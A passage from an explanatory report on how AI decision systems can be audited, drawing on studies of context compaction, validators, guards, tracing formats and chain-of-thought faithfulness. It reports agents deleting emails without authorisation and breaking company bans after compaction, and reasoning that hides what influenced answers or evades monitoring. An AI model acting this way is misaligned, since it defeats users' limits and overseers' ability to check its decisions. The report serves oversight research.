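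Compaction can make an accurate transcript misleading. If the harness compacted the conversation history before the model acted, the model had only the summary of that history, so the summary is part of the decision context and the original text is not. A reviewer who sees a rule near the top of the full transcript would naturally assume that the rule was in the model's context when it acted.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether an agent still follows a user's instruction after its history is compacted. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until they said so. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it into a summary, and a scripted message prompted the agent to continue without authorising any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. It deleted emails afterwards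 in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction in the next message reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so a lost instruction was not the only cause.

The team then inserted 15 different instructions into long histories of three kinds: chats, tool use and research. On average, the summaries kept 17 per cent of them. The team also collected 126 constraints from software developers' real bug reports and feature requests, and no compaction method kept more than 28.6 per cent of those. Retention was much higher in shorter histories, reaching about 90 per cent in tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens.

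Most of the models in those tests were fairly small. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used larger commercial models as coding agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one task the agent had to rebuild an existing program under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and no code derived from the original. The summarisation prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints, but the first summary dropped an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth dropped 1.93. Each summary draws on the one before, so a dropped rule cannot be recovered. The number of rules dropped per summary ranged from 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model.

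Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between developers and coding agents, which contained 269 constraints. Of these, 81 per cent survived the next summary, far more than in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. The models were different, and real users' instructions probably fit their surroundings better than inserted ones do, so neither figure is a general rate of loss. Summaries dropped 6.2 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9 per cent of those about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a summary keeps what the agent needs to continue the task, and an agent can continue without its prohibitions. This is a problem for reviewers, because compliance questions are mostly about how the work was done and what was off limits.

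Compacting a model's history can lead it to break rules, depending on where the rules are stored. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models company rules such as a ban on emailing outsiders, let the history grow, and then requested an action that the rule forbade. No model broke the rule while it was still in the history, but after one compaction, the models broke it in 30 per cent of cases. In a smaller test with three models, Chen delivered the same rules in different places. Compaction produced no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness preserved. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user instruction, by 45 when it was in the agent's stored memory and by 33 when it was in a tool's output.

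Chen's evidence that the missing rule caused the violations is fairly strong. Three judging models rated 81 of the compacted histories by majority vote. The agent never broke the rule in the 18 cases where the summary kept it, but did in 40 per cent of the other 63. With one model, Chen also edited the summary directly. Removing the rule led to violations in 60 per cent of runs, and restoring it eliminated them. However, Chen set a tight word limit for the summaries, and raising the limit from 15 words to 300 increased the share that kept the rule from 23 to 88 per cent.

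These results are reassuring about the 12-session line, because the insurer sends its system prompt with every request, but less so about an instruction an employee types during a long case, such as "don't send a refusal until the patient's doctor has replied".

A model can also break a rule that is still in its input. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had models read a file of eight formatting rules early in a simulated debugging session. Three rules required the model to include something, and five prohibited something. One model, Mistral Large 3, followed the ban on bullet points in 73 per cent of responses at turn 5 and 33 per cent at turn 16. It included the required incident number every time over the same turns. Gamage found this difference between prohibitions and requirements in three of the four models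 with detailed data. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, followed nearly all the rules throughout.

One rule required the model to end every response with the marker "AUDIT-OK". In Gamage's tests, the model kept producing the required text after it had begun to ignore the prohibitions, so the marker was no evidence that it had followed the other rules. An organisation that added such a marker to make its decisions easier to audit could therefore be misled by it. The rules were all about formatting, which makes violations easy to count, and Gamage acknowledges that nobody has tested whether models stop following more serious prohibitions at the same rate.

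An organisation can still make prompt rules easier to review by saving the exact text sent with each call, including any summary, as well as a version number. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any constraint into a separate list, which the harness appended to every summary. The list captured more than 90 per cent of the constraints in each of the three kinds of history. They did this to make agents obey the constraints, but a saved and dated copy of the list would also let a reviewer see which instructions were in force.

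Salle and colleagues tested a harness that wrote the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. The file did not improve the agents' scores, and on one benchmark GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with it. That is a reason not to offer the file to the agent, but the harness could still save it for reviewers.

### Validators and retries

When a validator rejects a draft, as the insurer's does, the software usually calls the model again, sometimes with a note about the error, until a draft passes or the software reaches its retry limit. The rest of the system receives only the last draft, so the earlier drafts and the reasons for rejecting them are lost unless the developers save them.

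This loss can hide a change in the outcomes themselves. Suppose, as an invented example, that the insurer's model would approve half of all requests. Approvals need a billing code and refusals don't, and the model forgets the code in 40 per cent of its approving drafts. Out of 100 first drafts, the validator accepts all 50 refusals and 30 of the approvals. The other 20 requests go back to the model, which again approves about half of them. By the time every request has a valid draft, the share of approvals is

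0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.375

The insurer now refuses about 62 patients out of 100 instead of 50, although nobody wrote a rule against approvals. For about a dozen of those patients, the first draft was an approval. The final drafts are all valid, and reading them would not reveal the problem. The effect would be smaller if the retry message asked the model to keep its decision and add the code.

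Retries can make up a large share of a system's activity. In *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) replayed sequences of tool calls against simulated tools, with planted faults and unsafe actions. When the only guardrail was a check that each call had the right format, the system made on average 3.3 times as many calls as the task required. The check blocked none of the unsafe actions. No language model took part, so the ratio doesn't measure how often a real model would need to retry, but it illustrates how much activity a log of final results could leave out.

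*Brain API* contains the only numerical comparison between a richer record and an ordinary log of checks. The richer record, which author Alexander Chernov calls a decision artifact, lists the options the system considered, the reason for each rejection, and the grounds for the final choice. The artifact contained answers to all six audit questions described earlier, and the log contained answers to two. The test covered ten decisions from a public library of 49 policy templates for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many servers. Each decision was a choice between one configuration that met a policy and one that broke it.

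Chernov built the system and chose the questions. The log failed four questions, two of which concern alternatives. The checker receives only one proposal, so the score follows almost directly from the design. The paper puts most weight on the sixth question, whether an auditor can derive the decision again from the record alone. This worked for all ten decisions, but the procedure only confirms that the system picked the highest-ranked option among those marked as passing. It would also confirm the choice of an option that the policy check had wrongly passed.

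The prototype also did not meet the paper's own definition of a decision artifact, because it saved no snapshot of the circumstances at the time of the decision and kept only an identifier for the original request. The experiment had no retry loop either. The idea still applies to the insurer's validator, which could store each rejected draft with the rule it broke.

Validators may also affect what a model writes. Many systems force the output into a fixed format, such as a form with named fields. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes a hard format constraint as a set of valid outputs, one of which the model must produce. So if the insurer's form has only a field for "approve" or "refuse" and a field for the code, the model has nowhere to write that it was unsure whether a specialist's letter was needed. The doubts in the approving draft would never be written,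 so no log could keep them.

Experimental evidence on this point is indirect. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a study of how format constraints suppress tool calling, cites growing evidence that such constraints may change a model's decisions as well as the layout of its answers. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) compared free and constrained answers on five classification tasks. For the smallest model, with about 1 billion parameters, the constraint turned a right answer into a wrong one in 11.6 per cent of cases on one task, sorting bank customers' queries. But for the largest, with 31 billion, constrained plain-text answers made a difference of at most 0.05 per cent in either direction on any task.

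That comparison measures correct answers, so it leaves open whether a form affects how a model states doubt. A model can give the same correct answer in a form but omit its caveats. Adding room for doubt to a form is easy. *Prober.ai* (2026), a tool that questions students about their essays, uses a strict format but lets the model leave some fields empty, so it can decline to quote a passage. An insurer could similarly add a field for missing evidence, but it would have to test whether the model used it.

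### Filters

A filter can act before or after the model, and its position determines what is lost. The insurer's filter deletes a sentence from the model's draft, so the insurer could have saved the draft first. A filter in front of the model, often called a guard, checks the incoming request. If the guard rejects the request, the system sends a standard refusal without calling the model. There is then no draft to save, and the record cannot show what the model would have answered.

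From the outside, a guard's refusal and the model's own refusal can look much the same. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured how many of the refusals credited to a guard actually came from it. The guard always returned the same fixed sentence, so the team counted exact copies of that sentence as the guard's refusals. A judging model then identified refusals among the remaining responses, which the tested model had written itself. A blocked request never reaches the model, so no response can fall into both groups. The guard's share is

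guard's refusals / (guard's refusals + model's refusals)

The team tested one guard with two models and two ways of wording harmful requests. It sent 100 requests through each combination and varied what the guard could read.

| What the guard could read | Refusals by the guard | Refusals by the model | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the request | 0 | All | 0% |
| The text as the model received it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
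| Extra information that no deployed guard would have | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The first two rows describe things that can happen in real systems, while the last describes something that happens only in laboratory evaluations. In the middle row, the guard caused fewer than half of the refusals that would be attributed to it in a results table.

In a separate comparison of two guards in front of the same model, 100 of 100 responses were refusals with the first guard and 91 of 100 with the second. The first guard produced 99 of its 100 refusals, but the second produced none, because the model itself refused all 91 requests. An organisation with the second guard could therefore replace the model, keep the guard, and lose protection that it believed the guard provided. A dashboard that counted only refusals would not reveal this risk, because the two guards would look about equally effective.

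Zhang and colleagues measured whether the guard or the model refused, not how much harm the guards prevented, and a system whose guard does nothing may still be safe. Anyone with the stored responses can later calculate how many refusals came from each, without running the model again. This requires the exact wording of the guard's standard refusal and the full response text, which OpenTelemetry's default settings leave out. The team warns that matching similar sentences would wrongly credit the guard with some of the model's refusals. If a developer rewords the standard refusal, the organisation therefore needs to keep the old wording and the date of the change. None of this would be necessary if the log had a field for which component refused.

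A record of the filter and its verdict may not be enough to check the verdict. Many filters, or guards, are language models, and the surrounding text affects their verdicts. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of guards in systems that retrieve documents and add them to the user's request, as the insurer's search tool does. The researchers gave five guards 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages attached. They also ran the guards on more than 54,000 model responses, with and without the passages. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict changed.

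With the passages added, the guards changed an average of 10.9 per cent of their verdicts on requests, ranging from 3 to 24 per cent depending on the guard, and 8.4 per cent of their verdicts on responses. In 72 per cent of the changed verdicts on requests, and in 64 per cent of a hand-checked sample of 150 changed verdicts on responses, the guard was right without the passages and wrong with them. The team set the guards to avoid random variation, so the passages probably caused the changes.

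Suppose a log records that a guard classified a request as safe, but includes only the request from the guard's input. A reviewer runs the guard again on the request and gets "unsafe". The logged verdict may be wrong, the organisation may have updated the guard since, or the retrieved passages may have affected the original verdict. The log doesn't show which explanation is right. The reviewer needs the guard's full input, in its original order, and the guard's version. Searching for the passages again is unreliable because the document collection may have changed too.

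The choice of filter also affects what disappears. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared seven systems on sentences from public web pages. Four were filters that developers use to clean training data, and three were guards for deployed models. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

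A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard was 0.60, but the third guard, Llama Guard, reached only 0.34 and 0.30 with them. One company's guard could therefore block a sentence that another's allows, and a log entry containing only the word "filtered" does not identify which standard was applied.

MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard also agreed moderately, at about 0.50, with a simple list of sexual words used to remove text regardless of context. Stranisci and colleagues cite earlier work which found that such lists remove harmless mentions of body parts. This matters for a health insurer, whose letters mention body parts all the time. The word list and all three guards also flagged sentences mentioning transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences mentioning cisgender people.

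Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of the text that the training filters flagged and 91.3 per cent of the text that the guards flagged. The researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary use. The students gave the same answer 85 per cent of the time, but they rarely voted to remove anything, so they would have agreed on about 72 per cent of the sentences by chance. Their own kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46.

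The sentences came from the web, and nobody has run a similar audit on benefit letters or insurance refusals. The results still justify recording deleted text in full. If a filter often removes text that a person would keep, a reviewer needs the original sentence to decide whether the deletion was a mistake.

### Guardrails that keep evidence

A guardrail can also improve the record. A model working alone answers without marking the points where it could have stopped. A guardrail creates such a point, and its code can record what it checked.

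Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) designed a system around this idea in *SAFESHIELD*. It uses existing kinds of guardrail and divides their work into four decisions: whether to accept a request, how to handle it, whether the retrieved documents are sufficient, and whether to release the answer. For each decision, including decisions to let something through, a "Decision Trace" stores who or what was responsible, the policy, the evidence consulted and the outcome. The paper also treats having no check on incoming requests as a decision to admit them all.

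Recording the passes also makes gaps easier to interpret. If a filter writes an entry every time it runs, a missing entry is a reason to investigate. In the physiotherapy case, such a trace would show which rule caused the deletion and what text the filter had used.

The experiments measured safety, though, and did not test whether reviewers could use the traces. In one test, Zhou and colleagues left every guardrail in place but withheld the retrieved documents from the final check. The accuracy of its decisions to release or block an answer fell from 96.0 to 69.5 per cent. This check was automated, but a human reviewer would probably not do much better without the documents. The system also handles only single requests with no memory of earlier ones, so the results don't apply to long cases.

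Sigdel and Baral propose a permission layer between an agent and its tools. The layer allows, denies or alters each call, or asks a person to approve it. Each log entry holds the policy's identifier, the reasons for the decision, a hint on how to fix a blocked call, and any changes the layer made. The entry also shares an identifier with the record of the call, so a reviewer can link the two. This is a large improvement over a validator that returns "invalid" and discards the draft.

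Their 225 simulated runs tested how well the layer controls tools. With no rules, the system prevented none of the planted violations and completed 35.6 per cent of its tasks. Under the strictest rules, it prevented 68.1 per cent of the violations but completed only 6.7 per cent of the tasks. Any organisation considering the strict rules for the sake of their logs would have to weigh this drop in completed tasks. However, a layer can also write detailed log entries under lenient rules.

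In their design, the layer logs each call before altering it, so the log keeps the original input, but it removes sensitive material from outputs before logging them. That order is sensible when the material is a password. If the insurer used it for its letters, the log would contain the refusal without the sentence about the medical guideline. To keep that sentence, the insurer would have to save the draft before the filter ran and restrict who could read it.

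## Measurements of what tracing tools and stated reasoning preserve

An insurer can save the draft before the filter runs only if its logging system can store it. Commercial tracing formats differ in what they can record. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) compares six of them.

### Six tracing formats compared

The formats come from Amazon's Bedrock Agents, LangChain's tracing service LangSmith, Anthropic's tool-use messages, OpenAI's toolkit for agents, OpenTelemetry as Google's Vertex Agent Engine exports it, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Solozobov ran one short example trace in each format through a program that groups the entries into decisions and grades how much the entries reveal about seven properties of a decision.

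A property is "fully fillable" if the evidence is present and complete, "partially fillable" if it is split or incomplete, and "structurally unfillable" if the trace has no entry of the right type. The fourth grade, "opaque", means that the evidence exists but an outsider cannot inspect it. The table shortens the first three grades to full, partial and absent.

| Property | Bedrock | LangSmith | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenTelemetry | MCP |
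|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Partial |
| Policy basis (the rule that applied) | Full | Full | Absent | Full | Absent | Absent |
| Operator identity | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Absent |
| Authorisation envelope (what the agent was allowed to do) | Full | Full | Full | Full | Absent | Full |
| Reasoning trace | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque |
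| Output action | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Post-condition state (how things stood afterwards) | Full | Absent | Full | Full | Absent | Partial |
| Completeness | 85.7% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 85.7% | 42.9% | 42.9% |

A full grade counts as 1, a partial grade as a half, and the other two grades as 0. OpenTelemetry has three full grades, and MCP has two full and two partial, so both score 3/7, or 42.9 per cent. A reviewer of the OpenTelemetry example could find out who was operating the agent but not what it was allowed to do, while a reviewer of the MCP example could find out what the agent was allowed to do but not who was operating it.

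All six examples record the action the agent took, but only three record the rule behind it, which a reviewer of the physiotherapy decision would ask about. The Bedrock example gets its full grade because it includes a guardrail step that names the policy in force, "refund-policy-v3". Solozobov points out that without that step the grade would have been "absent". The grades in the table therefore depend on one developer's choices and one program's way of reading the trace, as well as on the format. An insurer using Bedrock could easily fail to record its policy version, and one using OpenTelemetry could add it as a custom field.

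The OpenTelemetry example also has a full grade for inputs, even though OpenTelemetry records no messages by default, so a deployment at default settings would probably score below 42.9 per cent.

The pilot has one handwritten example per format, made with placeholder data to demonstrate the program, and no traces from working deployments. Solozobov designed the list of properties, built the program and classified the examples without a second annotator, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. He has published the files, so anyone can check the arithmetic, but checking it does not test whether the categories are sound. He plans a larger study with two annotators and 20 to 50 real traces per format, and says that the pilot does not rank the vendors. The pilot does give concrete examples of what he calls the "container fallacy", the assumption that a system with traces has the evidence a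 reviewer needs.

The seven properties do not include rejected alternatives, so even a score of 100 per cent would not mean that the insurer had kept the approving draft.

The reasoning trace is the only gap common to all six formats, but the paper's definitions partly determine this result. Its method labels model reasoning "opaque" in every format, and the definitions exclude the step-by-step events that some platforms record, such as Bedrock's entries on routing and tool choice. With reasoning fixed at zero, the highest possible score was 6/7, or 85.7 per cent, which Bedrock and OpenAI both reached.

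### A security scan, signed records and missing logs

Nian and colleagues support their five-part account of auditability with three sets of measurements, all made with their own tools. The first comes from Agent Audit, a program that searches source code for security faults. It scanned six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, and reported 617 findings. It rated 269 (44 per cent) as critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence band. About 64 per cent concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

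The scan did not measure record-keeping. Nian and colleagues argue that projects without basic security are unlikely to meet the harder requirements of an audit. That is plausible, but a tool that doesn't check its inputs can still log every call accurately, and a secure tool may log nothing. A security scanner would also be unlikely to report that SWE-agent does not save the replies it rejects, as Dai and colleagues found, because this gives an attacker no obvious way in. The scan's 617 findings are a reason to doubt these projects' records, but they can't be used to estimate what share of decisions a reviewer could reconstruct.

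The second set of measurements tests whether keeping good records slows agents down. Aegis, a program that sits between a model and its tools, intercepts each tool call, checks its content against a policy, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record, the strongest of the four integrity levels described earlier. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. These delays are negligible compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to reply. They cover the whole interception, including the policy check, so signing the record accounts for only part of them.

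Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that the team had prepared and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2 per cent). It records blocked, held and approved calls as separate events. The records identify the component that made a call but only part of the chain of delegation behind it.

These results make it hard to justify poor records by arguing that better ones would slow the system down. But Aegis stores the full arguments and output of every tool call, so the objections about storage costs and sensitive data remain. Aegis would also have missed the most important event in the physiotherapy case, because the validator rejected the approving draft without making a tool call that Aegis could intercept.

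The third set deals with text that has lost its log. Several agents write a report together, someone copies it into an email, and later a reviewer has only the email. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose giving each agent a secret key. While an agent writes, its key slightly changes the odds of each possible next token. In two tests of arithmetic and school mathematics, this had no significant effect on the accuracy of the answers. An auditor who holds all the keys can later calculate, for each agent a and each position t in the text:

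f(t, a) = [x_t(a) + x_{t+1}(a) + … + x_{t+w−1}(a)] / w

x_j(a) measures how well the token at position j fits agent a's key, and w is the number of tokens in the averaging window. In a passage written by one agent, that agent's average should be the highest. The auditor looks for points where the pattern of scores shifts, treats them as boundaries between agents, and assigns each passage to the agent whose key fits it best.

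With four to six agents, this method assigned 82 to 87 per cent of tokens to the right agent. Two language models given only the text and the number of agents got less than 33 per cent right. A simpler statistical method, which compares passages with a prototype of each agent's output and needs no planted signal, got 73 to 77 per cent right, so using the keys improved accuracy by about 5 to 12 percentage points.

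Finding out who wrote a passage is easier than finding out whose mistake caused a failure. The team tested the harder task on a different collection of transcripts, in which annotators had marked the agent responsible for each failure. It tried three procedures for identifying that agent, first with the full transcripts and then with the agents' names removed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

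| Procedure | No keys, names present | No keys, names removed | Keys, names present | Keys, names removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54.3 | 4.2 | 54.2 | 24.5 |
| Step by step | 35.2 | 0.0 | 33.1 | 21.5 |
| Binary search | 44.1 | 0.0 | 42.7 | 22.0 |

The 24 per cent in the last column should be compared with the 33 to 54 per cent in the column beside it, not with the 85 per cent, which measures authorship on other data. Accuracy still fell sharply when the names disappeared, though without the keys it was near zero. An investigator who relied on the recovered names would fail to identify the agent at fault in more than three cases out of four. That accuracy may be good enough to suggest where to look, but not to assign blame.

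The method also requires somebody to plant the signals while the agents are writing. An insurer that rents a model would need its provider's cooperation, because the keys alter how the model chooses tokens. Heavy rewriting erodes the signals, and the team did not test whether an attacker could forge or suppress them. Even when the method works, it can show only who wrote the text that survives. It could not recover the approving draft or the deleted sentence, because neither left anything in the patient's letter.

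### Whether stated reasoning names what influenced the answer

Many current models write out a chain of thought, a text of intermediate reasoning, before they answer. Saving this text might fill the row that was opaque in all six formats. If the insurer had saved it, a reviewer might learn why an approval had turned into a refusal.

That depends on whether the text mentions what actually influenced the answer. Researchers usually test this with hints. They ask a model the same question with and without a hint towards one answer, and pick out the cases in which the hint changed the result. Then they calculate:

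mention rate = influenced answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all influenced answers

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models acknowledge in their reasoning the hints that change their answers. The test used multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, such as a remark that the user favoured a certain answer or an answer placed in the question's metadata. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Someone who read only the reasoning would usually not have learned that the hint had influenced the answer.

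Newer models have replaced both of these, and the evidence was mixed even at the time. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), which appeared a few months earlier, found that models trained to reason mentioned such cues significantly more often than other models did. The two findings are compatible, because reasoning text can be more informative than older models' explanations and still leave out most of the hints that mattered.

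*Lie to Me* (2026) repeated this kind of test on newer models, using another language model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Average acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.8 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 74.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The kind of hint mattered about as much as the model. Across all models, the reasoning acknowledged hints about how a grader would mark the answer in 73.8 per cent of cases where they influenced the answer, but the rate was only 34.2 per cent for hints that put pressure on the model to be consistent. For Qwen3.5-27B, the rate was 96.4 per cent for grader hints and 24.2 per cent for hints that appealed to the user's opinion.

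DeepSeek R1 averaged 66.6 per cent in this test, far above its 39 per cent in Anthropic's. The difference probably doesn't reflect progress, because *Lie to Me* left hints that only rearrange the answers out of its averages, and the two studies used different judges. Mention rates depend heavily on how researchers set up the test, so none of these figures should be applied directly to insurance decisions. But the variation between kinds of hint matters to reviewers, because a model whose reasoning mentions one influence may omit another.

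OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published with the model on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an observer can infer properties of a model's behaviour from what it writes and does. OpenAI adds that its concerns about evasion come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

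An insurer would not normally tell its model to hide anything, so the tests under ordinary conditions are more relevant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes these tests. Astra carried out a task, and a second model answered a question about what Astra had done. The second model was shown either Astra's reasoning alone, its actions and outputs alone, or everything. OpenAI compared the second model's answers with the known facts.

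Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's at most lengths. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote less reasoning and more often wrote almost none. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more. Observers who could read the reasoning still did substantially better than those who saw only actions and outputs, so the reasoning is worth keeping.

One set of health questions, called "Patient Opinion", closely resembles the insurer's case. OpenAI made a controlled change to the input that shifted Astra's answers. The reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale", which made the influence hard to detect even when the reasoning was long. However, Astra's final answers to these questions cited the added material more often than Sol's did. A reviewer who had only the reasoning could miss an influence that the answer mentions, which is one reason to keep the two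 together.

A model can consider much more than it writes down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Astra could solve about half of competition mathematics problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, without writing any reasoning. The equivalent figure for Sol was 3.6 minutes. AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high if Astra was trained on similar problems. If it is roughly right, Astra could probably decide a routine physiotherapy request without writing down any reasoning.

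### When the provider withholds the reasoning

An insurer may never receive the full text of a model's reasoning. Some providers withhold it or return only a summary, which the customer cannot compare with the original.

FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, treats this as a limit on how auditable a system can be. It describes four tiers of record-keeping. Tier 0, for low-stakes uses where a leak would be worse than a missing record, keeps almost nothing about decisions. Tier 1 keeps enough to reproduce what happened. Tier 2 adds the system's reasoning, which it should generate and log before each tool call. Tier 3, for high-risk transactions and fully autonomous systems, adds detailed context and protection against tampering.

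According to FINOS, an organisation whose provider hides the model's reasoning cannot fully reach Tier 3, however much it spends, and should document that limitation. FINOS gives OpenAI's o1 as its example, and although that model is now old, the problem persists. During AISI's tests of Astra, the interface did not return reasoning summaries consistently, and up to 80 per cent were missing from long simulated cyberattacks. OpenAI reports that AISI warned this could undermine monitoring that relies on the summaries if it also happened in deployment. It would also leave gaps in a customer's archive, so a customer who plans to store every summary should also record when one is missing.

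The explanation that FINOS recommends at Tier 2 is a partial substitute. A developer can tell the model to state its reasons before it acts, and the customer receives that statement as ordinary output. This means the explanation exists before any complaint, which is a major advantage. But the model may have written it after reasoning that the customer cannot see, and the explanation is separate from that reasoning. An insurer should label it as an explanation the model gave on request, not as a record of how the model reached the decision.

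Some of a model's reasoning may not exist as text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that a technique called recurrent depth leaves part of Astra's reasoning outside natural language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues criticised the original report, by The Information, for causing undue alarm. The system card says that Astra also has more control over what its reasoning contains than Sol did, and that OpenAI is quite confident that changes to the architecture did not cause this. That statement does not settle how much of Astra's reasoning happens outside the text. For any reasoning that does, even a provider that disclosed everything would have no text to share.

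### What a stored reasoning text is evidence of

If the insurer saved the full reasoning when the model produced it, that record is good evidence of what the model wrote in that run before its answer. The model then generated the answer with the reasoning in its context, so the reasoning is part of the decision context, like the passage from the insurance policy. A reviewer should want to see it even if it is an incomplete account. A summary is weaker evidence because the model did not necessarily work from that wording.

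A reviewer can learn more from what the text mentions than from what it leaves out. If the reasoning for the refusal cites the 12-session limit and the missing specialist's letter, the reviewer has strong evidence that the limit was in the prompt for this request, which the insurer's code archive alone could not establish. The reviewer also has some reason to think the limit mattered, although a model can mention a consideration that did not affect its decision.

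The absence of a factor from the stated reasoning proves much less than its presence. A patient's postcode may have affected the result even if the reasoning never mentions it, just as hints changed answers in the experiments without appearing in the reasoning. An insurer accused of treating some neighbourhoods worse than others could not clear itself by producing a thousand reasoning texts that don't mention postcodes.

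The hint experiments also suggest a better test for that accusation. An auditor could send the patient's request to the system 100 times with the original postcode and 100 times with another, changing nothing else. If the system refused 30 times with the first and 55 times with the second, the postcode would almost certainly be influencing its decisions, whatever the reasoning contained. The test could not prove that the postcode caused this particular refusal, because each run depends partly on chance. It would also require the exact prompt, the retrieved documents, the validator and filter settings, and a model version that the provider still runs. The insurer can save all of these except the model, even if the provider releases none of the reasoning.

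## What dashboards show and hide about trade-offs and accumulated risk

Dashboards summarise many cases at once, so they can reveal faults that no single case would show, such as an effect of postcodes on refusals. If a chart showed that refusals doubled in the week after the insurer's developers installed the validator, a reviewer would know to check the validator.

Much of the evidence on summary figures comes from hospitals, whose record systems show clinicians warnings and log how they respond. Most of these warnings come from fixed rules, so the findings apply to AI only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, though, because in both cases software makes a recommendation, a person clicks a response, and a manager later sees the total.

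*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined six months of alerts at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. About 1,500 different alerts interrupted users, and 11 of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides, meaning alerts the user did not accept or acknowledge. Reading patients' files one at a time could not have revealed this pattern.

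Overrides of three of the 11 alerts had risen sharply. Overrides of one, which warns that a patient's isolation precautions don't match an infection, jumped in April 2023, mostly at one site. A panel of more than thirty experts was unfamiliar with the alert, and technical staff found no fault in its logic. Interviews explained the jump: the clinic had recently ended universal masking for COVID-19, many nurses at the site were new, and they thought that checking isolation was the infection-control team's job. Al Wahsh and colleagues remark that the executives' dashboards could not explain such trends. An investigator who arrived after those nurses had left would have seen the rise on the chart but could not have asked them about it.

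### What a total leaves out

An overall rate can be far from the rate in every group it combines. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* covers a hospital system that flags doubtful prescriptions at three levels. The system intercepted 96.9 per cent of those flagged at the mandatory level, 54.2 per cent at the warning level and 1.0 per cent at the reminder level. Overall, it intercepted 40,877 of 123,914, or 33 per cent. If the hospital moved some warnings down to reminders, which clinicians mostly ignore, the overall rate would probably fall, and a chart of that rate alone would not show why.

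A steady overall rate can also hide large differences between groups. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* tracked 2,361 alerts about painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process the drugs. The yearly override rate stayed between 34 and 40 per cent from 2020 to 2024. The rate ranged by specialty from 4 per cent in emergency medicine, which had only 75 alerts, to 57 per cent in rheumatology.

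Some summaries leave out cases. *FIRE* (2026), a paper on making large-scale software experiments more reliable, charts the combined burden of two classes of failure as its guardrails came into use. It excludes records without a reported value and gives neither absolute values nor the share of each class. The paper discloses these omissions, so readers can tell that one class might have grown while the other shrank.

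Attempts that a guardrail corrected are easy to lose, just like the insurer's earlier drafts after a retry. In *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026), language models managed the traffic between servers, and a guardrail cut back any plan that went beyond fixed limits. It intervened in 1.63 per cent of steps overall, in 5.2 per cent for one small model, and never for several others. The logs kept each model's original plan next to the one the system carried out, which made it possible to calculate these rates. If the logs had kept only the executed plans, the small model would have appeared to stay within the limits as consistently as the others.

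### How accuracy can rise while one kind of error quadruples

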